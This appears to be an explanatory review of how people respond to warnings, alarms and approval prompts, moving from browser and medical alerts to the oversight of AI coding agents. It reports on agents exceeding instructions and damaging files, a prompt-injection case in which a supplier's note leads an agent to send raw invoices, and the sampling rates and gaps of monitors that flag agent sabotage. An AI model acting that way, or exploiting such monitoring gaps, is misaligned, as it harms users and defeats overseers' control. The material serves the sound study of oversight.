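| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

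The new text alone added 1.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and the new design added another 26. The yellow background did worse than the grey one, although the researchers had expected it to help.

The gain lasted. After Google released the grey version to everyone, causing the fall in click-through mentioned earlier, people turned back at 62% of warnings. Several months later, the figure was 61%. The novelty had probably worn off by then, although most users saw this warning no more than once a month.

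However, people did not understand the new warning much better. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. Of the people who read the new text, 49.2% chose the right answer (a hacker might read the email), compared with 37.7% for the old text. Guessing between the two possible answers would have produced 50%. When asked what a hacker could see if they ignored the warning on a bank's website, only 18% chose bank statements, whichever text they had read. Most thought everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their computer.

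A layout that favours the safe option does so whether or not there is an attack. Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings were true, but suppose that 1 in 1,000 was. Among a million warnings, raising the share of people who turn back from 37%, the rate before the redesign, to 62% would protect 250 more people from an attack and keep about 250,000 others away from a safe page. That is worthwhile only if an attack does about 1,000 times as much harm as a lost visit. It may well do so, since an attacker could steal a password while a lost visit usually wastes a minute or two, but the same design would be a nuisance on a warning about something trivial.

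Hiding the option to proceed can also lead people to bypass the warning. In an earlier laboratory study that Felt and colleagues cite, some participants asked if they could switch browsers because Firefox's warning was too complicated to get past. Felt and colleagues checked Chrome's help pages for complaints from people who could not find the link and saw none, but they could not count people who gave up or opened another browser.

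A warning can improve both people's understanding and the safety of their choices. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* describes a later Firefox warning with plainer text and a section on what the user could do about the problem, and reports that it met the company's goals for both. But the Chrome experiment shows that a designer can change what people do without improving their understanding, so a high rate of safe choices is poor evidence that people understood the warning.

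### Alarms that state how likely a fault is

A graded alarm, which researchers call a likelihood alarm system, shows how strong the evidence for each alert is, which gives people a reason to treat some alerts differently from others. An ordinary alarm has two states, such as green and red. A graded alarm might keep green but use yellow for a possible fault and red for an almost certain one.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared an ordinary alarm with a graded one in the simulated chemical plant described earlier, where people judge containers while ordering chemicals. The ordinary alarm was right 43% of the time. The graded one raised the same number of alerts, but its red alarms were right 88% of the time and its yellow warnings 29%. People responded to about 70% of the ordinary alarms. With the graded system, they responded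 to 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the yellow warnings. They ignored more alerts in total, but mostly ones that were probably false.

A further experiment added a fourth stage. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, gave 44 students one of three systems, each raising 68 alerts per 100 containers. About 29 of those alerts were true. The students could not check the containers, but the researchers told them how often each colour was right.

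| System | Response to each colour | Faulty containers repaired | Sound containers repaired needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Red: 38 of 68 | 16 | 22 |
| Three stages | Red: 16 of 16; yellow: 12 of 52 | 18 | 10 |
| Four stages | Red: 16 of 16; amber: 12 of 18; yellow: 1 of 34 | 20 | 9 |

(The last two columns are estimates. They multiply the number of responses by the share of each colour's alerts that were true.)

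Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with a three-stage alarm than with the ordinary alarm, and fewer still with a four-stage one. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults, which are usually a plant owner's biggest worry, did not differ significantly between the systems.

A further problem with the fourth stage is that students treated its yellow warnings almost as if they were green. They responded to only one in 34, although about six of those 34 (18%) indicated a faulty container. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that people may have reduced the four stages to two, so an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well. Ignoring yellow was the right policy in this game, where both kinds of error carried the same penalty. But in a real plant, where a fault can cost twenty times as much as a stoppage, a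 label meaning "possibly" could lead people to ignore faults that are well worth checking.

Checking makes graded alarms more useful. In the earlier experiment, being able to check containers against the raw data improved decisions with both systems. People's other work suffered with the ordinary alarm, because they couldn't tell which alerts to check, but not with the graded one. The graded alarm with checking gave the best results overall. All of these results come from short laboratory sessions with known probabilities. A designer who doesn't know how often each colour is right can't give users the same help, and if red alarms are often false, people will presumably stop trusting them.

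### Fewer alerts, sorted by severity

Hospitals have tried a similar approach with drug interaction alerts, sorting them into tiers by how dangerous the interaction is and interrupting the prescriber more forcefully for the worst ones. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts from one year at two American teaching hospitals that used the same service to detect interactions. One hospital sorted its alerts into tiers and the other displayed them all alike.

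| Alerts | Accepted with tiers | Accepted without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 10% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |

The hospital with tiers used hard stops for the most severe interactions, so the software would not let prescribers go ahead. The 100% therefore does not show that they found the alerts convincing. The difference for moderately severe alerts is better evidence, because prescribers in both hospitals could override those. But Paterno and colleagues did not assign hospitals to a system at random, and the two may also have differed in staff, patients or habits.

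A label such as "very severe" helps only if it is accurate. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where software produced 38,409 very severe alerts between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of those, so most of the reviewed overrides seem to have been sound. The software searched for interactions over too long a period and ignored patient data, such as heart measurements that would have ruled out a danger. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for half of the alerts.

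If the overrides that the pharmacists reviewed were typical, hard stops would have caught about 1,100 orders that the pharmacists saw reason to change, but would also have blocked about 33,000 that they did not. The systematic review of computerised alerts cites a case in which an alert that was almost a hard stop led to clinically important delays in treatment. Pharmacist review of overrides catches errors more slowly but does not delay treatment, and prescribers in this hospital accepted 79% of the pharmacists' recommendations.

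Hospitals can correct or switch off their worst alerts. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a hospital where 81% of the physicians surveyed felt overwhelmed by alerts and 55% admitted to dismissing them unread. The hospital removed two types of alert, one for powerful drugs and one for multiple prescriptions, which together had produced about 13,000 alerts a month, and prescribing did not change significantly.

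That suggests the two alerts had little effect, and removing them spared physicians many interruptions. It does not show that physicians then paid more attention to the remaining alerts, which is the main hope behind reducing the number. A few extra errors could also have occurred without significantly changing overall prescribing, because the errors that matter are rare. To find out, a hospital would have to count the harmful interactions that reached patients before and after the change.

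*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a recent review, finds that tiered alerts, mandatory override reasons, and software that learns which alerts to suppress have each proved feasible in single-site studies. The last needs particular care, because software that learns from prescribers' dismissals will learn their mistakes along with their sound judgements. It might, for example, suppress the kidney-function alerts described earlier, most of which clinicians were wrong to override.

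### Being told about failures and experiencing them

Training can address the opposite problem, trusting an automated system too much. The simplest kind is a warning that the system sometimes fails. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared this with letting people experience a failure. Engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

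The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid then worked perfectly throughout training. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten training faults. To make sure these students learned of both misses, the researchers had them record every fault and gave them feedback after each unit. Without these steps, some would probably have overlooked the misses and concluded that the aid was reliable.

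In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been told that it could fail, 80% overlooked the fault until the system had reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. When the aid missed again three faults later, the rates were 22% and 18%. The first group had learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. Learning this way is safe in a simulator, but on a real spacecraft there might be no second chance to apply the lesson.

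Students did not carry the lesson over to other kinds of failure. At the end of the test, the aid raised an alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Those who had experienced missed alarms did no better than the rest. In an earlier experiment by the same group, students whose aid gave wrong diagnoses during training later checked its diagnoses more carefully, but they did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. This fits the distinction between compliance and reliance. People learn how far to trust an alarm separately from how far to trust the aid's silence, so training has to include both kinds of failure.

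The sizes of these effects are very uncertain because the analysis included only 23 students. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, ran a larger test with 88 students and a similar simulation. Half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It was then right either 5 or 20 times before giving another wrong diagnosis at the end. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure (4.5%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20.4%).

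Over a session of about two hours, students who had seen the automated aid fail early looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the other students. The gap did not shrink during the session. In this task, the extra checking did not take significantly longer. Trust in the aid fell sharply after the first failure and recovered slowly.

More checking did not prevent every error. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had checked all the information needed to tell that it was wrong. Four of those five seem not to have fully taken in what they saw, like the voters in Ann Arbor who looked at a misprinted ballot and missed the error. This kind of training mainly gets people to check, and some who check will still miss the error.

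*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, in experts or beginners. The experiments are consistent with this if "prevent" means eliminate, but they also show that the right training can greatly reduce particular errors. How long the benefit lasts is much less clear, because both experiments tested people within hours of the failure, while an operator whose alarm misses one fault in five years would need to remember her training for years.

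### An explanatory video for voters

An election office can train voters by sending them a video. Researchers in Germany tried this with a revised version of the Swiss voting procedure, in which people scan a printed code for their choice instead of clicking on it. They posted voting materials to 60 people, of whom 50 completed the study at home. The website removed the return code and told everyone that the system had checked it. Half of the letters recommended a nine-minute video, which explained every step and twice highlighted the telephone number for voters to call if they had a problem.

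Of the 26 people whose letter recommended the video, 17 (65%) called to report the manipulation, as did 15 of the 24 people without the recommendation (63%). The study calls these detection rates, but they measure how many of the people exposed reported the manipulation. Eight more people, four in each group, said afterwards that they had noticed it but not called. They gave reasons like those of other silent voters, such as that it was late in the evening, calling was too much effort or they had made a mistake themselves.

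The study was too small to show that the video is useless, since its result is compatible with anything from a drop of about 24 percentage points to a gain of about 30. One reason for the small difference is that many people didn't finish the video. Eleven watched all of it, nine watched part and six never started.

Nine of the 11 voters who watched the whole instructional video reported the manipulation, compared with two of the six who did not watch. Of the 31 people who read the printed materials before starting to vote, 23 reported it, compared with 9 of the 19 who did not read them. The video may not explain the difference between those who watched it and those who didn't, because people who sit through nine minutes of instructions are probably careful already. An election office can't make other voters careful by offering a video that mainly careful people will watch.

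The printed materials may have made more difference than the video. In the earlier laboratory experiment by Kulyk and colleagues, only 2 of 20 people using the original Swiss materials noticed a similar manipulation. The later study's different setting and younger participants could explain part of the gap. Still, every voter has to use the sheet to vote, while watching the video takes nine minutes of extra effort.

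### Deciding in advance whom to obey

Some alerts leave no time for checking or weighing probabilities, and people may receive two contradictory instructions. Aviation handles this with a fixed rule. Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which detects other aircraft on a collision course and issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

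On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on both aircraft died, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) describes how the Tupolev's crew received an instruction to climb from their collision avoidance system (TCAS) and an instruction to descend from a Swiss air traffic controller almost simultaneously. They followed the controller's instruction, while the Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS instruction, which was also to descend.

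Either source of instructions might have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The controller planned for the Tupolev to pass below the Boeing while the Boeing stayed level. The TCAS instructions would have taken the Tupolev above the Boeing while the Boeing descended. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS. A pilot's best choice therefore depends on what the other crew is doing, which she can't find out in the few seconds available. A rule that everyone follows TCAS solves this problem if all crews know it in advance. Even a pilot who thinks the controller has the better view should follow TCAS, because the other crew is relying on her to do so.

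The crew of the Tupolev had no such clear rule. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the German investigators found the international regulations on responding to these advisories ambiguous, and that national authorities and manufacturers interpreted them differently. The pilots' guide to TCAS described it as a backup to air traffic control, so a crew could reasonably conclude that the controller's instructions took priority. American rules already gave priority to TCAS, according to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*.

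In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided after a trainee controller contradicted a TCAS instruction. In its report on the incident, Japan asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to clarify which instruction takes precedence, but the report came out 11 days after the collision at Überlingen. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, ICAO changed its regulations in November 2003, and a TCAS resolution advisory now takes precedence over a controller's instruction.

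The new wording removed the ambiguity, but this does not show how often pilots follow the alert. A crew under pressure may still hesitate when an air traffic controller's instruction conflicts with it.

A fixed rule for responding to alerts prevents people from using their judgement when an alert is wrong. This works well in aviation, where an unnecessary climb does little harm and a wrong decision can kill everyone on board. It works less well for drug alerts, because a physician usually has time to check the patient's record and needlessly withholding a drug can delay treatment.

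A voter who finds that the website contradicts her polling sheet is in some ways like a pilot who receives conflicting instructions. St Gallen's rule that the printed information takes precedence settles which source she should follow, as the TCAS rule does for a crew. But unlike a pilot, she has probably never practised handling such a conflict.

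## Approval prompts and review of AI agents' work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task itself, for example by editing files, running commands or sending email. An approval prompt is a request that a person allow or refuse the agent's next action. Unlike an alarm, the prompt usually appears only because that type of action could do harm, not because anything seems wrong. A programmer working with an agent can face dozens of security decisions a day, and nearly all of them have the same right answer.

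### What the person sees

The model can change a file only by writing a request that a surrounding program carries out, sometimes only after the user approves it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines how coding agents do this. Some requests use built-in tools for reading and writing files, so the surrounding program can identify exactly which file is involved. Others are shell commands, lines of text that can start any program on the computer.

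In one example, a user asks OpenAI's agent Codex to replace "hello" with "replaced" in a file. The approval prompt shows a script that checks that the file exists, makes the change and searches for the result. The user has to read this script to find out that it changes only one word. One of the user's options is to approve the script and never be asked about that editing command again.

Short commands can be just as unclear, because the text of a command doesn't always show what it will do. The command "python3 setup.py" runs whatever the file setup.py contains. A routine command to build a project can run code that an attacker has hidden in a third-party component, and that code can read the user's login keys for other computers.

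Sometimes an action awaiting approval is dangerous because of what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the prompt would alert the user.

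For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Four relied at least partly on frequent approval prompts. The usual alternative was automatic review by another AI model, which users could not inspect or control very well.

### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues also analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm. Among the cases of harm or attack with a known outcome, 40% involved irreversible damage.

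Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not give enough information to judge the action (a few reports belong to both groups). A clearer prompt would have helped only in the second group, since people who have turned prompts off don't see them. But Zhong and colleagues argue that the two problems are connected, because people turn prompts off when they get too many and learn too little from them.

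These counts don't show how much protection prompts give, because they leave out users who refused a dangerous command and so had no damage to report. Prompts were also only one of several weak points. The model's own mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and failures of other safeguards contributed to 218.

### How often users approve

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval of every file change and shell command by default, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

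Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. The rate alone can't establish this, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were harmless. A better clue is that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, so they clearly do object when they have something readable to judge. However, people also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% is weak evidence of how often they spot danger.

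Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off some or all approval prompts, either by using the mode that skips all permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Automatic approval was on in 80 of the damage reports, or 28%. If a quarter is typical of coding agents, that is roughly the share one would expect if prompts made little difference. The comparison is rough because the reports cover 13 products and a longer period.

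*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an Anthropic study from February 2026, found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in 9%. Experienced users seem to check less beforehand and step in more often once the agent is working. That suits mistakes that develop slowly or are easy to reverse, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone can interrupt it. The study notes that default settings may explain part of the change, since users start with manual approval and have to choose anything else.

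### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether people notice a bad request. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI model reviews actions in place of the user.

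| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

(Anthropic gives the totals and the two cases of disagreement. The other two counts follow from these.)

The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers would have added little as a second check, because they refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

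Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have become habituated, or they may have reasonably concluded after 50 harmless requests that the next would be harmless too. Alternatively, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

The testers were working on someone else's code in a test environment, so they had little to lose, and the rate would probably be higher than 13.6% for people working on their own computers. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Even so, people would have to do more than six times as well as the testers did to match auto mode.

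Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without review. A model reviews other actions using the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to approve something harmful. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the approval prompts return.

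In tests from March, the system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague request, such as "clean up the PR", as permission.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they would differ if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode.

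The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Reviewers who approve more with experience

People also judge an agent's work after it is finished. On the code-sharing site GitHub, an agent proposes a change by submitting a pull request, which someone usually reviews before the change becomes part of the project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how these reviews changed as reviewers gained experience. They used 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 people, who each reviewed at least ten such pull requests over about seven months in 2025.

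| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

(The third row is the remainder after the first two.)

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the number of line comments fell by 22%. Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%, because each half averages over a long stretch of experience. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

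In the same projects, approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about all code. These are monthly averages for groups of reviewers. Only 26 people had reviewed enough agents' code in both the earlier and the later months, too few for Yu and colleagues to compare each person's earlier and later reviews.

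### Careless or better informed?

Approvals may have risen because reviewers stopped looking closely, or because they learned that agents' code deserved more trust than they had first given it.

Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation, mainly because reviewers who approved more also commented less. They argue that people who had only learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly. But reviewers often comment because they found a problem, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, even from someone who reads every line. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but most of that is probably waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

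The agents received updates during 2025. If these had improved the code for everyone, approval should have depended on the date of the review, but Yu and colleagues found that it depended mostly on the reviewer's experience. This is evidence against the second explanation, but it isn't conclusive. Each reviewer gained experience as time passed, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate, especially because half of the reviewers had done 17 or fewer reviews. People may also have got better code from the agents as they gained experience, if they learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them.

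Reviewers seem to have become more approving of agents in general, rather than learning which ones to trust. Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by nearly the same amount, 9 to 10 points, for Devin, Codex and GitHub's Copilot, though the numbers are small. If these reviewers had learned which agents to trust, approval should have risen more for some than for others. In the full sample, approval rose by 9.1 points for Copilot, 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, and fell by 1.4 for Cursor, but only the change for Copilot was clearly more than chance.

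To settle the question, researchers would need to know what share of faulty changes reviewers approved, early and late, because the overall approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers are missing more faults. Suppose a reviewer first sees 100 changes, half of them faulty, and approves 26 sound ones and 4 faulty ones. Later she approves 42 of another 100, again half faulty. If the 12 extra approvals are all sound, she still approves 8% of the faulty changes and holds up half as many sound ones as before. If the extra approvals are all faulty, she approves 32% of the faulty changes.

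Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality. Researchers could do so by planting known faults or by tracing later bugs to the reviews that missed them. Tracing takes less work but counts only bugs that somebody eventually finds. The share of approved changes that turn out to be faulty would not be a reliable measure of how well reviewers catch faults, because it also falls when agents write better code.

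Even a rising miss rate would not prove that reviewers were careless. Under the decision rule described earlier, it makes sense to check less as faults become rarer, as long as a missed fault does not do too much harm.

### Faults planted in an agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, a laboratory study, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults in an AI agent's code. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills completed six programming tasks with the agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code that visibly failed the automatic checks for another, and code with a fault that the checks missed for the third. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

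Participants fixed 10 of the 36 hidden faults in the first round (28%). After seeing their results, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second round (51%). The feedback may have made them more careful, but they also had more practice by then, and there was no comparison group that went without feedback.

People rarely knew when they had missed a fault. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a hidden fault remained, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Better programmers fixed more of the faults, but frequent users of AI agents did no better than infrequent users.

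Seeing the agent fail made people more alert, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the hidden fault. The second figure comes from just six people. In the spacecraft simulation, by contrast, students who saw an early failure kept checking for about two hours.

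A clearer display of an agent's work does not necessarily help people find errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge answers from a web-browsing agent. A new display listed each task's requirements and marked whether the agent had met them. People judged 77% of answers correctly with this display and 73% with the ordinary record of the agent's steps, which is not a meaningful difference. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 without it. The display showed a green tick even when the agent had wrongly assessed a requirement as met, which may have reassured people.

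### Stating the consequence

Hossain and colleagues tested a prompt that tells the user what an action would do. In the invoice example, the prompt repeats the instruction to send only summary totals and shows that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows. The user still has to decide whether sending it breaks the instruction. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompts.

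| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by a further 8 points, but this could be due to chance.

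Real requests are unsafe far less than half the time. Suppose 1 in 1,000 is unsafe and people respond at the rates in the table. Over 100,000 requests, replacing the short description with the fullest prompt would stop about 31 more unsafe actions. People would also refuse about 5,800 more safe actions and spend roughly 470 more hours responding. That could be worthwhile for payments or deletions, but hardly for every file edit.

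The statement also has to be correct. Participants saw accurate statements, but in a separate test the software that would have to produce them detected only 89.2% of violations. When the software misses a violation, a harmless-sounding statement gives the user even less reason to refuse.

### Fewer prompts and standing rules

Another idea is to prompt people less often so that they pay more attention to each prompt. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested two ways of doing this with 113 people who did not work in software. The participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

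| Who decides | People | Prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% |
| AI model allows some actions and refers the rest | 44 | 10 | 53.9% |
| User sets rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The AI model removed eight harmless prompts and kept all seven that people should have refused, but people did not block more of those seven. This suggests that removing harmless prompts is not enough by itself, although the sessions took only about 11 minutes and someone who answers prompts all day might still benefit.

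People who set rules in advance did worse than people who reviewed each action individually. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group.

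Those who chose "never" did not see these prompts, so the people who saw them may have been more permissive to begin with. But that can't explain the whole gap, because 60% of excessive actions went ahead even when counting those the rules allowed or blocked automatically, compared with 40% when users were asked to approve every action. Yan could not establish why, but people who had already set rules may have felt protected and looked less closely at the prompts.

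### Undoing, rotating and sampling

Zhong and colleagues propose postponing most of the user's decisions until the agent has finished. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It asks beforehand only about access to sensitive files, because nobody can undo a password leak. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other three, the user could still have rejected the changes at the final review, but the test did not show that a person reading the list of changes would have spotted the problem.

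Two papers make other recommendations but don't test them, so these have even less evidence behind them. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, rechecking long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their approval rates alongside later defects. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents wears down the skills it requires, and recommend deliberate pauses, training in recognising fatigue, and rotation.

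These studies also didn't test sampled review, in which people thoroughly examine a random share of an agent's actions and let the rest through. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes, 100 of them faulty. Reviewers who check 1,000 at random and catch 80% of the faults in them would find about 8. Reviewers who glance at all 10,000 and catch 13.6% of the faults, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, would find about 14.

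Sampling is therefore a poor way to stop individual faults, unless reviewers choose the riskiest changes instead of random ones. It is better for measuring ordinary reviewers' performance. A thorough second review of a sample of changes they have already judged can show how many faults they approved, and repeating it every few months would show whether they were missing more.

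## Responding when a monitor flags an AI system

Random sampling catches few individual faults because most of what reviewers read is harmless. AI companies therefore use monitors to choose what people review. A monitor is a program, often an AI model, that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags any that look suspicious. Unlike an approval prompt, a flag means something looked wrong, and it often reaches a person only after the agent has acted. That person has to decide whether the agent misbehaved and what to do about it.

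### From a score to a person

A monitor can score each action for how risky it looks and flag those that reach a threshold. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) used simple rules and an AI model to score, from 0 to 100, the risk of 125 actions a coding agent might take. A threshold of 10 would have sent a person 88% of the actions Turan had labelled safe. A threshold of 35 would have sent 26% of them, but a higher threshold also lets more dangerous actions through. The system caught every dangerous action only when it flagged nearly everything. Turan deliberately chose many difficult cases, so a monitor should do better on ordinary work. However, dangerous actions are also much rarer in ordinary work, which lowers the share of flags that are correct.

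Flagged cases then join a queue. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitored its own employees' use of Claude Code in February:

1. An AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the agent's code edits and shell commands, for more than 90% of employees. Each time, it also read what the agent had done earlier in the session.
2. The supervisor flagged about 10,000 cases a week.
3. A second AI model removed common kinds of false alarm.
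4. A summarising tool condensed the remaining transcripts, which are the full records of what the agent did.
5. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

A supervisor that samples 10% of actions can see more than 10% of the bad ones, because it also reads the actions before each one it samples. If it samples actions independently, it has a 10% chance of seeing a bad action that comes last in the session and an 89% chance of seeing one followed by 20 more actions.

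By August, people were reading about 50 sessions a week, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that summarises the company's next risk report. One monitor covered all the output from common agent tools. Another covered 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model used tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. According to the post, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

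### A reviewer's workload

Anthropic's February report gives no review times. If reading a transcript takes 15 minutes, the workload would be as follows.

| What people read in full | Transcripts a week | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| The February selection | 20 | 5 |
| The August selection | 50 | 12.5 |

Reading every flag would take more than 60 full-time reviewers. Fifteen minutes may also be far too short to review a long session. One transcript that Anthropic later investigated contained 1,881 actions, and a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need more than five hours.

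In February, the researcher read about one flag in 500 in full. For the rest, Anthropic depended on the filter and the summaries. The supervisor had caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks in Anthropic's largest test and at least 98% in three smaller ones, but Anthropic did not test the filter this way or evaluate how well its follow-up investigations catch misbehaviour. A good result for the first stage doesn't establish that the whole process works. Hypothetically, if the filter kept 90% of the real attacks that the supervisor flagged and the researcher recognised half of those, the process would catch 0.91 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 41%, of the attacks that the supervisor reads.

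Neither the supervisor nor employees had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to serious sabotage, so by that standard every flag so far had been a false alarm. Some flags probably pointed to smaller problems, since the agent very occasionally did things like using login details in a way the user had not intended. Even so, a researcher who reads 20 transcripts a week without finding sabotage has good reason to expect no sabotage in the next transcript.

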